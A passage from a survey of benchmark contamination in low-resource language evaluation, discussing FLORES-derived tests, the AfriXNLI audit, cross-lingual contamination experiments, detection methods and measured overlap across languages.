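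Uppadhyay and colleagues found some evidence that models recognise English test items more often than items in other languages. They showed seven models an original item among four near-copies, in which GPT-4.1 had replaced some words with synonyms, and asked which was the original. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On AfriMGSM, which consists of GSM8K problems in English and in African languages, the models picked the original for 45.7% of the English items and 15.3% of the others. On MGSM, which covers mostly larger languages, the figures were 44.0% and 29.6%.

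The comparison is not fair, however, because GPT-4.1 was worse at writing the near-copies in some languages. In Amharic, its near-copies differed from the original AfriMGSM items by only 5.8% on average, which makes the right answer almost impossible to pick out even for a model that has seen it. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that a low score in a small language may reflect poor near-copies rather than less exposure. One model's score on identical English items also changed by 23 percentage points when the researchers replaced "AfriMGSM" with "MGSM" in the question.

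Famous tests also get more protection. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes removing test sets from the training data but warns that some contamination may remain. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 recent model releases and found that only three reported any check for contamination, all using methods designed for English benchmarks. Although a little-known test in a small language is less likely to be copied, developers are also less likely to remove it from training data.

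## What happens when many benchmarks are made from a few originals?

Many tests in small languages are made from a few originals, just as much of the text in these languages comes from Bibles and Wikipedia. In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025) gathered 38 test datasets in 59 African languages to compare embedding models, which represent the meaning of text as lists of numbers. Only four of the 14 tasks in these datasets cover more than 18 languages, and all four rely at least partly on one translation benchmark, FLORES.

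African languages with more datasets draw on more varied sources. Uemura and colleagues also made a smaller version with 13 datasets in nine languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili. Five come from FLORES and one from XNLI, an older test of reasoning about sentences. The other seven, which include news articles and everyday requests, come from other sources.

### The FLORES family

*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a test set built from 3,001 English sentences. They come from three sister projects of Wikipedia, namely Wikinews, the children's books of Wikijunior and the travel guide Wikivoyage. The developers chose 842 articles and usually took three to five consecutive sentences from each. Professional translators then translated every sentence into each of the other languages, so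 the test set is *multi-way parallel*, meaning that the same sentences exist in every language. FLORES-200 later extended it to about 200 languages. The public part has 2,009 sentences, divided into "dev" (997) and "devtest" (1,012). The developers did not release the other 992.

Goyal and colleagues started from English partly because several low-resource Wikipedias had few articles with well-structured sentences. They also could not have found enough qualified translators to work separately on each of thousands of language pairs.

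Other researchers then turned the public sentences into new tests:

- For *SIB-200*, a test of sorting sentences by topic, Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023) labelled the English sentences and applied the same labels to the translations. They kept 1,004 sentences in 205 languages and dialects. For many of these languages, it was the first public test of language understanding.
- For Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The Belebele Benchmark*, took 488 passages directly from FLORES-200. They had 900 multiple-choice questions written in English and then translated.
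- For *FLEURS*, a speech dataset in 102 languages, Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) asked native speakers to read the 2,009 public sentences aloud, with up to three readers per sentence.

Researchers have built further tests from these. *2M-BELEBELE* (2024) matches FLEURS recordings to Belebele passages to test listening comprehension in 74 languages, with new recordings for the missing parts. *Fleurs-SLU* (Schmidt, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) combines FLEURS with both Belebele and SIB-200. Contributors are also still adding languages to FLORES, typically by translating the same original English sentences, according to guidelines from the machine translation conference WMT (2026).

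### What one leak exposes

If a web crawl picks up a complete FLORES-200 file and a developer trains a model on it, the model will have different advantages in different tests.

| Test | What the model must produce | What the leaked file contains |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES | A translation | The sentence and its translation |
| FLEURS | A transcript of a recording | The transcript, but no recording |
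| SIB-200 | A topic label | The sentence, possibly with a related label |
| Belebele | An answer about a passage | The passage, but no question or answer |

The leak reveals complete answers only for translation and speech recognition. In Belebele, the model gets the passage during the test anyway. Earlier exposure could still help if the model saw the passage next to its English translation and so understands it better than other text in that language. Bandarkar and colleagues excluded the model BLOOMZ from their analysis because its developers had used FLORES-200 to train it to translate.

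The English sentences in FLORES were online before the test existed. When a model is tested on translating into English, these sentences are the reference answers, so one Wikivoyage page can contain the answers to several items in about 200 languages. But the page does not contain the sentences to be translated. A model could benefit only by matching, for example, a Yoruba sentence to its English original in the training data, which is hard for a model that handles Yoruba poorly.

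Developers can also contaminate one test by using a related benchmark's training set as intended. Conneau and colleagues assigned 1,509 FLORES sentences to the FLEURS training set. Since the dev part of FLORES has 997 sentences, at least 512 of them come from devtest, which researchers often use for final translation scores. The number may be lower in any one language, because about a fifth of the sentences had no valid recording in the first version. Training a combined speech and text model on the FLEURS training set may therefore expose the model to much of the FLORES translation test.

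SIB-200 divides its sentences into training and test sets separately from FLEURS. If both divisions were random, about 153 of the 204 SIB-200 test sentences would be in the FLEURS training set. Schmidt and colleagues avoided this problem by regrouping the SIB-200 sentences to match the FLEURS division. That would hardly work for Belebele, because its passages average about four sentences, and with a random division only about 1 in 260 passages of that length would contain no FLEURS training sentence.

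Shared origins also make average scores less reliable. Uemura and colleagues rank models on their smaller collection by averaging 12 scores, five of which come from FLORES. Their own model averaged 63.7 and Google's Gemini embedding model 63.1. A leak that raised each of the five FLORES scores by 1.5 points would create a lead of that size. There is no sign that this happened, but because five of the scores depend on the same sentences, the average is narrower evidence than it appears.

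A derived test can inherit protection as well as risk. *Tailoring MT to Audience and Intent* (2026), a dataset drawn partly from the newer translation test BOUQuET, keeps that test's access terms so that web crawlers do not collect it. Bandarkar and colleagues made Belebele openly available, acknowledging that it might end up in training corpora but judging that the benefits of open release far outweighed this risk.

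### The AfriXNLI audit

XNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AfriXNLI is a translation of part of XNLI into 16 African languages, with the original English and French versions included. Each version has 450 development items, for adjusting models, and 600 test items. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, wanted to use AfriXNLI to study when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. An audit of the benchmark came first, in three steps:

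1. Ogunade searched XNLI's development and test sets for exact copies of AfriXNLI's English items. Of 1,050 sentence pairs, 1,047 (99.7%) were there word for word. The development items came from XNLI's own development set.
2. Ogunade then checked the model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. MiniLM and mDeBERTa, two of the three models in the study, had trained on XNLI's development data. The card for the third, XLM-R-large, mentions inference data in 15 languages but not which parts.
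3. Finally, Ogunade scored each model separately on the development and test items. A model that had seen only the development items should do better on those.

The overlap directly affects three versions: English, French and Swahili, the only African language that XNLI already covered. The models' accuracy on these versions was as follows:

| Model | English dev → test | French dev → test | Swahili dev → test |
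|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 88.7% → 76.0% | 92.7% → 72.0% | 89.1% → 62.2% |
| mDeBERTa | 100% → 89.0% | 99.8% → 86.7% | 99.3% → 74.2% |
| XLM-R-large | 99.8% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.5% | 97.3% → 97.8% |

If the development and test items are equally hard, the gap between a model's scores on them estimates score inflation. For mDeBERTa, the gap is 11 points in English and 25 in Swahili. The model had more room to improve in Swahili, where it got a quarter of the unseen items wrong but scored nearly perfectly on the items it had seen. This supports the idea that exposure can inflate scores more in a language that a model knows less well. But mDeBERTa had trained on the items with their answers, which is a much stronger form of exposure than encountering a sentence in a web crawl.

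XLM-R-large shows no such gap and gets every English test item right, possibly because it trained on the test items too. On the 15 African languages that XNLI does not cover, it averages 52.3%, where guessing would get 33.3%. That drop alone is weak evidence of contamination, since the model could simply be much better at English. Stronger evidence comes from mDeBERTa, which does about as well on those 15 languages (54.5%) but scores 11 points lower than XLM-R-large on the English test and almost 24 lower on the Swahili one.

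According to Ogunade, the audit's string search and AfriXNLI's own documentation establish that the items are shared. MiniLM and mDeBERTa's exposure to the development items is also established, since their model cards report it and their scores are consistent with it. XLM-R-large's scores suggest that it was exposed to the test items, but Ogunade says this is not established.

Most of the African-language versions, including the Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu translations, were not in the models' training data, but some of the same items were there in other languages. Ogunade could not measure how much this helped the models, because no uncontaminated test of the same kind covered as many African languages.

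If XLM-R-large did train on the test items, the scores suggest that this did not help much. It would have learned the right answers to all 600 in English, yet it got almost half of their translations wrong in the 15 other languages. mDeBERTa, which reportedly trained only on the development items, did no worse. This is weak evidence because it compares two different models. Comparing mDeBERTa's development and test scores in those 15 languages would be a better check, since it had seen the development items in other languages but not the test items.

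English scores may be the most inflated here, and researchers often judge African-language scores against them. XLM-R-large scores 48 points lower in the 15 languages than in English, while mDeBERTa, whose English test score appears to be clean, scores 34 points lower. Contamination in English can therefore make models look worse at small languages, relative to English, than they are.

### Contamination through translation

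A translated or adapted test has *inherited contamination* when a model was trained on the original. This matters for low-resource languages because many of their tests are translations of English ones. Whether the contamination inflates scores depends on how well the model can apply what it learned in one language to another.

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this in the opposite direction in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*. They translated three English multiple-choice tests into seven languages, including French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, and trained two models on the translations until the models had largely memorised them. Each training run used one test in one language. They then tested the models on the English originals.

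One of the models, LLaMA3-8B, scored 63.8% on the MMLU exam questions before this training. Training on the English questions raised the score to 98.0%, compared with 80.6% for the Spanish translation and only 65.3% for the German one. On MathQA, a mathematics test, the score rose from 42.0% to at least 81.7% with every language. Results were mixed on the third test, which has science questions, and training on the Korean version lowered the score. Yao and colleagues, who had used LLaMA3-8B itself to translate the questions, suspected that poor translations were the cause.

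An n-gram search cannot find this kind of contamination, because a Spanish sentence and its English original rarely share eight words in a row. Testing the model on the English text mostly failed too. In one such test, researchers gave versions of LLaMA3-8B MMLU questions and measured how much of the original answer options each version reproduced. The version trained on the English test reproduced 73% of the word sequences, the uncontaminated version 10%, and the versions trained on translations 5% or less.

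Yao and colleagues had more success when they replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This should make the test easier, because an answer about chemistry is obviously wrong in a question about history. The clean model's MMLU score did rise, from 63.8% to 90.1%, but the score of the model trained on the French translation fell from 79.2% to 36.5%, presumably because it had memorized all the options as correct answers. The method worked less well on MathQA, where most of the contaminated models improved slightly.

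Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, repeated the experiment in Arabic with four other models. They mixed none, 10%, 50% or all of the translated test items into the training data. Every model's English MMLU score rose with each increase. Between no exposure and full exposure, Mistral's score rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen's from 55.3% to 58.1%. On XQuAD, where models find answers in a supplied passage, the results were inconsistent, and Mistral's score collapsed at full exposure.

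Each step also gave the models more practice with exam questions, so some of the MMLU gain may come from that practice rather than from remembering answers. Gemma started at 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and reached 28.4%, so it may have learned little more than how to answer in the right format.

These experiments show that contamination can cross between languages a model knows reasonably well, but the experiments used much higher doses than a web crawl would normally supply. They do not show that a leaked English test raises scores in Yoruba. The model would have to understand the Yoruba question well enough to connect it with the English one. Earlier work that Abbas and colleagues cite found that models can recall memorised English text when asked in other languages, including some with fewer resources, but that is different from answering more test items correctly.

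### Different words, same meaning

A translation is one kind of *semantic duplicate*, a text with the same meaning as a test item but different wording. Semantic duplicates can also arise by accident, when two people independently write the same exercise. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. The search covered 1% of the pretraining text and all the fine-tuning data, which is used for later, more specific training. Software picked out the texts closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

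Every item in MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the items in CodeForces, which consists of harder competition problems. The MBPP result is not surprising, since one of its tasks is to flatten a nested list, and many programmers have written functions to do that. Rare exercises in small languages probably have fewer accidental duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a test and measured its score on both halves. On MuSR, which contains long reasoning puzzles, the score rose by about 20 points on each half, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the half the model had seen and 2 on the other half, while reworded copies added 9 and 7. On a third test, which contains logic puzzles, reworded copies barely helped. Training on texts that were merely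 similar to test items had little effect.

The gains on unseen items remain on new questions of equal difficulty from the same test, so they are not score inflation in the strict sense. But they mostly disappeared on related tests, which means the model had learned something narrower than general reasoning. If translation tests work the same way, training on the public FLORES sentences could raise scores on the 992 private ones, and keeping those private would not fully solve the problem. This is uncertain for small languages because the experiments covered only English reasoning and programming tests.

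### A Swiss German recogniser trained on its test

About 5 million people speak Swiss German, but it has no standard spelling. Speech recognisers for it usually produce Standard German text, so they have to transcribe and translate at the same time. They are often tested on the All Swiss German Dialects Test Set (ASGDTS), which has 5,750 recordings totalling 13 hours. In 2024, a developer named Michaud released a version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser with a word error rate of 17.5% on this test, compared with 28.6% for unmodified Whisper.

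Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, found that the recogniser's model card lists the test set, ASGDTS, among several datasets on which the developer "trained and evaluated" the model. The card does not clearly separate training from test data, but on a plain reading, the developer trained the model on the test set.

To see how much this could matter, Akeret trained unmodified Whisper on ASGDTS alone and tested it on 200 of the same recordings. Its error rate fell from 25.7% to 13.9%, lower than that of Michaud's system. Phi-4-multimodal, a larger model that combines speech recognition with a language model, reached 3.9% when trained and tested on the full set. By comparison, Akeret's best recogniser trained without the test data had an error rate of 25.6% on the full set, after training on 1,367 hours of other Swiss German speech.

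The experiment does not show how much of Michaud's improvement came from exposure. ASGDTS made up only 13 of about 870 hours of that system's training data. In Akeret's experiments, models that had already trained on other Swiss German speech improved less from training on the test set, and the one with the most training still had an error rate of 20.9% afterwards.

Akeret's experiment also does not distinguish between memorising the test sentences and learning their style. The same Swiss German sentence can have several good Standard German versions, but the word error rate is calculated against only one. Akeret estimated that 11.3 of the best recogniser's 25.6 points of error came from acceptable differences in wording. A model trained on the test set learns the style of wording used in the references, which might also help it with recordings it was not trained on. Training on half of the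 recordings and testing on the other half, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with their tests, would separate the two effects.

Akeret also calls two other published systems contaminated, with error rates of 12.1% and 17.1%. Neither is known to have trained on its test recordings. Their training and test data come from the same collections or research group and share a transcription style, which can lower the error rate even if no test item is in the training data. These systems used different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable with Michaud's.

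Scarcity explains only part of this case. Several Swiss German datasets have restrictive licences, and a developer with few ready-made transcripts has a reason to use every one available. But Akeret collected 1,190 hours of speech with Standard German text from public broadcasts, parliamentary debates, films and YouTube. The 13 hours of ASGDTS were a small addition to the 870 that Michaud had, so leaving them out would have removed little training data. The more direct cause seems to be that the developer did not keep the test separate from the training data, which can happen in any language.

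## How much overlap has been found?

Searches of open training data have not consistently found more test items in small languages than in large ones. The overlap they found ranges from none to 39% of a test, depending mainly on whether the test and the training data came from the same source.

### African languages

Kwon and colleagues searched for six public tests in collections used to train language identifiers. One of the collections was GlotLID-C, whose African-language text is 73.1% religious. The researchers counted a test sentence as contaminated if a single training sentence contained all of its 4-grams.

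The test sentence "The ferry to the island leaves at nine" has five 4-grams. The training sentence "On Sundays the ferry to the island leaves at noon" contains the first four but lacks "island leaves at nine", so it would not count as a match. A long sentence has to appear almost in full to count. A four-word sentence has only one 4-gram, so it matches any training sentence with those four words in a row.

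The table gives the share of each test that Kwon and colleagues found in GlotLID-C and in AfroSimba, a much smaller collection.

| Test | Type of text | Found in GlotLID-C | Found in AfroSimba |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | Translated articles | 0% | 0% |
| SMOL | Translated sentences | 0.04% | 0% |
| UDHR | Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 0.97% | 1.75% |
| CommonLID | Web pages | 7.19% | 1.41% |
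| MAFAND | News | 8.13% | 0.37% |
| MCS-350 | Children's stories | 14.15% | 1.47% |

The large amount of Bible text probably doesn't explain these figures. None of the six tests comes from the Bible, so a corpus could be almost entirely scripture and still contain few of their sentences. The larger component of AfroSimba is 94.7% religious text, yet AfroSimba contains less of most of the tests than GlotLID-C does. (Its small size would also reduce the overlap.)

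Shared sources are a better explanation. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) lists storybooks and news sites among the main sources of GlotLID-C, and the two tests with the most overlap consist of stories and news. Children's stories also tend to have short sentences, which match more easily under this rule. FLORES+ consists of new translations, and none of its sentences matched.

GlotLID-M and ConLID, two existing identifiers trained on GlotLID-C, beat Kwon and colleagues' own models only on MAFAND and MCS-350. The researchers suggest the overlap may have helped. But the leads are only 0.7 and 1.5 points on a 100-point accuracy measure, and both identifiers trail on CommonLID, where the overlap is almost as high as on MAFAND.

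Kwon and colleagues also trained three other models separately on GlotLID-C and on their own collection, which had no detected overlap. All three scored 4 to 6 points lower on MAFAND when trained on GlotLID-C. The existing identifiers' advantage on MAFAND may therefore come from how they work rather than from overlap with the test data. These programs only identify the language of a text, so the same overlap might affect a language model differently.

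### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

Kargaran and colleagues had applied the same 4-gram rule to an earlier version of GlotLID-C, looking for sentences from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They first removed the shortest 35% of sentences in each language. The collection and the Declaration had 374 languages in common:

- In 292 languages (78%), none of the test sentences appeared in the training data.
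- In 57 languages, fewer than 10% did.
- In 25 languages, more than 10% did. All of these were high- or medium-resource languages.

If small languages were more exposed, one would expect the opposite. The comparison is unusually fair because the text and the search rule were the same in every language. Most of the matches came from Wikipedia and Tatoeba, a website where volunteers collect example sentences and translations. A large Wikipedia is more likely than a small one to have an article that quotes the Declaration, and a larger corpus is more likely to contain any given sentence.

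The Declaration is an unusual test because its text has been public for decades in hundreds of languages, and nobody had to look for test sentences in a small Wikipedia or a Bible. The result is therefore evidence about how often people copy a well-known text, but it is little evidence about tests built from the few sources in a small language.

GlotLID-C also mostly leaves out web crawls. A crawl that reached a website with all the translations could contain the whole Declaration even in very small languages, so the overlap with a language model's training data might be different.

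### FLORES in 208 languages

Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in their tokeniser study *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, searched the training text that Chang and colleagues had collected for the *Goldfish* language models. That collection was supposed to exclude FLORES, but web pages in it could still contain copies.

The researchers took the first ten tokens of each FLORES sentence and counted how often they occurred in the training text for the same language. They checked over 2,000 sentences in each of 208 languages and found no matches in 72% of the languages (about 150). Samoan had 7,155 matches and was the only language with notable contamination, so they left it out of their study.

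The 7,155 matches are occurrences, so the same sentence can be counted more than once. If the collection contained every public FLORES sentence, each would appear between three and four times on average. The same total could also come from a few hundred sentences on pages that appear many times in the collection.

Translators wrote the Samoan sentences for FLORES itself, so these copies probably did not come from a shared source. More likely, the collection included web pages containing the published test or a dataset made from it. Samoan was not among the languages with the least text, since it would have been one of the 98 with enough data for the main experiments, about 300 megabytes.

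Such an outlier is easy to miss. Someone who checked 20 of the 208 languages at random would have a 90% chance of leaving out Samoan, and might conclude that the whole collection was clean.

The search was fairly rough. A ten-token match can be just a common opening phrase, so the data for some languages with a few matches may contain no FLORES sentences. The search would also miss a copy whose first word had changed.

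### How match length changes the count

The same corpus can look clean or badly contaminated depending on how long a match has to be. Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) show this for Basque in *Latxa*. They collected 4.2 billion tokens of Basque to train a language model, then searched this corpus for their test items after removing very common words. They reported results for several match lengths, based on how long the items in each test were.

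| Test | Shorter match | Medium match | Longer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (questions about Wikipedia passages) | 97.1% at 3 words | 71.0% at 5 words | 16.4% at 10 words |
| EusProficiency (language exams) | 34.1% at 3 words | 6.4% at 4 words | 0.6% at 6 words |
| EusExams (public service exams) | 13.6% at 6 words | 7.1% at 9 words | 0.1% at 15 words |
| Belebele | 0% at 40 words | 0% at 51 words | 0% at 64 words |

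Each figure covers only items at least as long as the match. Many of the shorter matches are probably ordinary phrases. In EusExams, they include the names of laws and government offices, which appear all over the web. The QNLI matches are more serious because the passages came from Wikipedia and the corpus contained the Basque Wikipedia, so the model was exposed to them. Etxaniz and colleagues found no questions and answers alongside the passages, so they did not count those items as contaminated.

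The zeros for Belebele are stronger evidence against overlap in complete passages than in single sentences. The shortest match length reported for this test was 18 words, not counting common words, and many sentences are shorter. The search also covered only the new Basque corpus. Etxaniz and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 2 and could not search its original training data.

Short matches cause the opposite problem, because common phrases can be flagged as contamination. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model, checked some of the model's fine-tuning data against every sentence in two translation tests. The check removed about a fifth of one group of records, mostly because of phrases such as "thank you very much", which also occur in a test of everyday conversation. The developers then exempted 77 such phrases.

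Researchers can also score partial matches. *Infini-gram mini* gives each test item a score equal to the share of its substrings that occur anywhere in the corpus:

$$\eta=\frac{\text{substrings found in the corpus}}{\text{all substrings of the item}}$$

If the substrings are 4-grams and the corpus contains only the Sunday ferry sentence, the test sentence scores 4/5, or 0.8. That is a high score, but the test sentence would not count as a match under Kwon and colleagues' rule.

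Overlap percentages can also be confusing because they may be shares of the training corpus or of the test set. *MultiSynt/MT* reports that matches with test sets are very rare relative to the size of its training corpus. But even if a billion-word corpus contained an entire test of 1,000 sentences with 25 words each, those 25,000 words would make up only 0.0025% of the corpus.

### Spelling and word structure

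Text searches probably miss more copies in languages without a settled spelling. Suppose each word has an independent chance *v* of being spelled differently in the test and in the training data. The chance that a run of *n* words still matches is

$$(1-v)^n$$

If one word in ten differs, a 4-word run matches 66% of the time, an 8-word run 43% and a 13-word run 25%. A search for 13-word runs would then miss three-quarters of the copies of a 13-word sentence.

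Yoruba is a likely example, since many Yoruba Wikipedia articles lack the accent marks that careful writers use. If a test author takes a sentence from Wikipedia and adds the marks, most of its words may no longer match the original. Removing all accent marks before searching for overlap would help, but it would also make some different words look identical.

Differences in word structure can also hide overlap. Arnett and colleagues mention a single Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". A run of eight words can therefore cover much more text in Inuktitut than in English, so a search that works well for English may miss copied Inuktitut sentences. Counting tokens instead of words would not solve this.

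These problems make a low figure for a small language weaker evidence than the same figure for English. They are unlikely to explain all the zeros, though, because FLORES has a fixed text in each language, and a web page that copied the file would normally keep its spelling.

### When the test and the training data share a source

Some of the highest figures come from cases where researchers took the test and training data from the same source. *SAGA* (2026), which presents a training method for Nordic languages, reports that 28% of its Norwegian test sentences were also in the training data, compared with none of its Danish ones. The Norwegian test and training data both came from the Norwegian Wikipedia.

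The overlap was also zero in Icelandic, the smallest of the three languages. The two Icelandic collections had little in common, since one contains modern news and web text and the other contains prose from the 10th to the 18th century. If scarcity alone determined the overlap, Icelandic should have had the most.

The overlap can also vary widely within one language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, found that 175 of 450 logic questions (38.9%) shared a 13-gram with the training data. The figure was 0% for the mathematics and common-sense questions. The logic questions and some of the training data came from the same collection of problems, ProofWriter. The researchers had checked their other sources for overlap but skipped ProofWriter because they assumed it was used only for testing.

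The Tamil developers made a similar mistake. They had a list of test items to keep out of the fine-tuning data, but FLORES was missing from it because the download had failed. They discovered this later and added a separate check. Such errors can happen in any language, so a developer's statement that a test was excluded does not prove that the training data is clean.

*Agaram 2.5B* also compares a large language, English, with a small one, Tamil, within the same test, which is rare. The developers searched the model's pretraining data for 13-token runs from each side of the translation pairs, and counted a sentence as clean if fewer than 5% of its runs appeared there. Most Tamil sentences were clean. The overlap was mainly in the English sentences that FLORES and another test had taken from Wikipedia and related sites.

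English was more exposed than Tamil, even though the developers had built the corpus around Tamil. After they removed the affected pairs, 887 of 1,012 FLORES pairs remained. Scoring only these changed the model's pre-fine-tuning results by at most 1.1 points on chrF, a translation score from 0 to 100 that counts matching sequences of characters.

### Testing models without seeing their training data

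Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of exposure in the model itself. Oren and colleagues devised a method that uses the order of the items in a test. If the items have no natural order, a model that has never seen the test should assign about the same probability to every order. A model that trained on the published file may have learned the order of its items.

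The test works like this:

1. The researchers give the model the items in their published order and add up the log-probabilities that it assigns to the tokens.
2. They shuffle the items and calculate the total again, repeating this *r* times.
3. They count the shuffled versions that score at least as high as the published order. Call this number *b*.
4. They calculate how likely such a result would be by chance:

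$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+r}$$

With 768 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 1/769, or about 0.0013. A model can't process thousands of items at once, so researchers divide a large test into groups, called shards, and combine the results.

In *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024) applied this method to seven benchmarks, including FLORES, XNLI and XQuAD. They tested seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Aya 23, and two versions each of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. Anyone can download these models and read the probabilities they assign, which the test requires. For each benchmark, the researchers took 5,000 items spread evenly across its languages and divided them into 48 shards.

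Ahuja and colleagues found signs of contamination in 45 of the 49 combinations of model and test. The exceptions were both versions of Llama on a news summary test, and Aya on a paraphrase test and a test of everyday reasoning. At a threshold of 0.0013, chance would produce about 0.06 false alarms in 49 checks, so it does not explain the result. The result was always the same for the original and instruction-tuned versions of a model, which led them to conclude that the exposure happened in pretraining.

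However, the method can produce false alarms if the items have a natural order, as the consecutive sentences from each FLORES article do. A sentence about a volcano's eruption is easier to predict after one that introduces the volcano, even for a model that has never seen FLORES. XQuAD may have the same problem if questions about one passage appear together.

Mixing languages could also cause false alarms. FLORES has about 200 languages, so 5,000 items would mean roughly 25 per language, and a shard of about 104 items would contain at least four languages. If the items were grouped by language, shuffling them would make the text switch languages more often and so be harder to predict. Ahuja and colleagues do not say how they ordered the items within a shard.

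False alarms are a less likely explanation for the positive results on XNLI and on XStoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending to a story. A smaller study using the same method found no contamination on either test in older versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. If the order of the items alone caused the positive results, those older models should probably have tested positive too, although a smaller study is also less likely to detect any effect.

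Even if all 45 results are correct, they do not help compare contamination in high- and low-resource languages. Each result covers a whole benchmark, so a model that had seen only the English and French parts of XNLI could be flagged as contaminated just like one that had seen every language. The method also does not measure how much of the benchmark the model saw.

Researchers have rarely checked detection methods on models whose exposure they control. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) did so in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*. They trained models on test questions and compared several detection methods, some that reordered the material and some that used n-grams. An n-gram method was consistently the most accurate. Their experiments used multiple-choice questions, so the ranking may not hold for translation tests like FLORES.

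### Brazilian exams

In *Benchmark Data Contamination in Underrepresented Languages*, Vilar, Maia and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in four Brazilian Portuguese benchmarks made from exams, including university entrance exams and the bar exam. They tested models with TS-Guessing, which hides part of a question, such as a wrong answer option, and asks the model to fill it in. They also searched training data for 50-character matches with the benchmarks.

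They report consistent evidence of contamination and conclude that models with stronger memorisation tend to get inflated scores. The evidence of contamination seems stronger than the evidence that it inflated scores. A more capable model may be better both at guessing missing text and at answering questions it has never seen, so a link between these two abilities does not show that contamination raised the scores.

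Another Brazilian project found much less overlap. The developers of *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) checked their own training data and found matches for 73 test items, or 0.49% of the total. They then read all 73 and sorted them by cause:

- 26 were standard legal text, such as the name of a law.
- 23 were past exam questions that exam-preparation websites had republished.
- 19 overlapped with other datasets. One paragraph accounted for many of these, because the test asks about it in 16 different ways.
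- 5 were coincidences involving well-known works of literature or culture.

At least 31 of the 73 matches were not leaks in any useful sense, because they were legal texts or coincidences. The clearest leak was a bar exam question whose invented case, including the names, appeared almost word for word in the training data.

The two studies examined different models and training data, so their results don't contradict each other. They also provide little evidence about the smallest languages. Brazilian Portuguese gets less research attention than English, but it has a great deal of text online. Republishing exposed the exam questions in the same way that copying exposes popular English tests.

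### Changing the names in FLORES

If a model has memorised a test, changing some of the details should lower its score. Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *CULTIVAR*, used this idea to look for contamination with FLORES. They selected 200 sentences with at least two names each and had GPT-5.5 rewrite them to be about another place while keeping the sentence structure. A sentence about Stanford University, for example, might become one about a university in Nigeria. People who knew the language and had lived in the place then checked every rewrite and left about 70% unchanged.

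Chen and colleagues had 32 open-weight models translate the original and changed sentences into English and compared the BLEU scores. The result covers 27 combinations of language and place, including Yoruba in Nigeria and Malagasy in Madagascar.

Most models scored within 2 points of their original result on the changed sentences, but Aya Expanse 8B lost 8.9 points and Seed-X-PPO-7B lost 9.7. Both had scored over 50 on the original sentences, ahead of much larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 44.

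Chen and colleagues looked for memorised text by counting how often translations contained words from the original English reference that the change had made wrong. A model that reproduced FLORES from memory would output many such words. The rate was around 1% for every model. Seed-X had the highest, at 1.2%, but a model that did slightly better on the changed sentences had almost the same rate. The researchers concluded they had no direct evidence of word-for-word recall.

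The two models may still have adapted to FLORES in a less literal way, such as by learning its typical sentence structure and word choice. A manual check of Chinese translations supports this, because Seed-X made more errors than Qwen3.5-9B (61 versus 54) even though its BLEU scores were clearly higher on all three versions of the text. But the models could also be bad at translating unfamiliar names, which would lower their scores on the changed sentences even without any exposure to FLORES.

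The small languages did not show larger drops. Averaged over all models, scores rose by 2.5 points for Malagasy, 2.1 for Konkani, a language of western India, and 1.5 for Yoruba. The largest drop was 4.3 points, for Chinese moved to Singapore. If models had memorised more of FLORES in small languages, one would expect larger drops in those languages.

This is only weak evidence against greater exposure in small languages, because the changes also affected how hard the sentences were to translate. Chinese sentences became easier when their setting was changed to the United States and harder when it was changed to China, partly because models struggled to write Chinese names in Latin letters. Yoruba and Malagasy already use Latin letters, so a model can often copy a name directly. The models also translated into English, so the experiment could not show whether they had memorised the Yoruba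 or Malagasy translations.

### Small and large languages compared

For translated texts, the evidence suggests that small languages have less overlap on average. The Declaration of Human Rights appeared more often in the training data of larger languages, and FLORES sentences appeared more often in English than in Tamil. Copying is the main risk for such texts, and larger languages have more web pages where copies can appear. But a small language can still have severe overlap, as Samoan does.

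Nobody has made a comparable study across languages of tests taken from a language's own Wikipedia, Bible or news sites. Hao and colleagues' argument about shared sources is most plausible for these tests, which include speech tests in which people read Wikipedia sentences aloud. The 28% overlap in Norwegian shows that such tests can be contaminated, but so can English tests built from Wikipedia, such as SQuAD. The studies used different search rules, so their figures do not show which language is more exposed.

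It is also unclear whether overlap varies more between tests in small languages than between tests in English. In the searches described here, it ranges from 0% to 39% for small languages. English tests vary about as widely. In a single web corpus, *Infini-gram mini* found almost none of the mathematics test GSM8K but about two-fifths of SQuAD.

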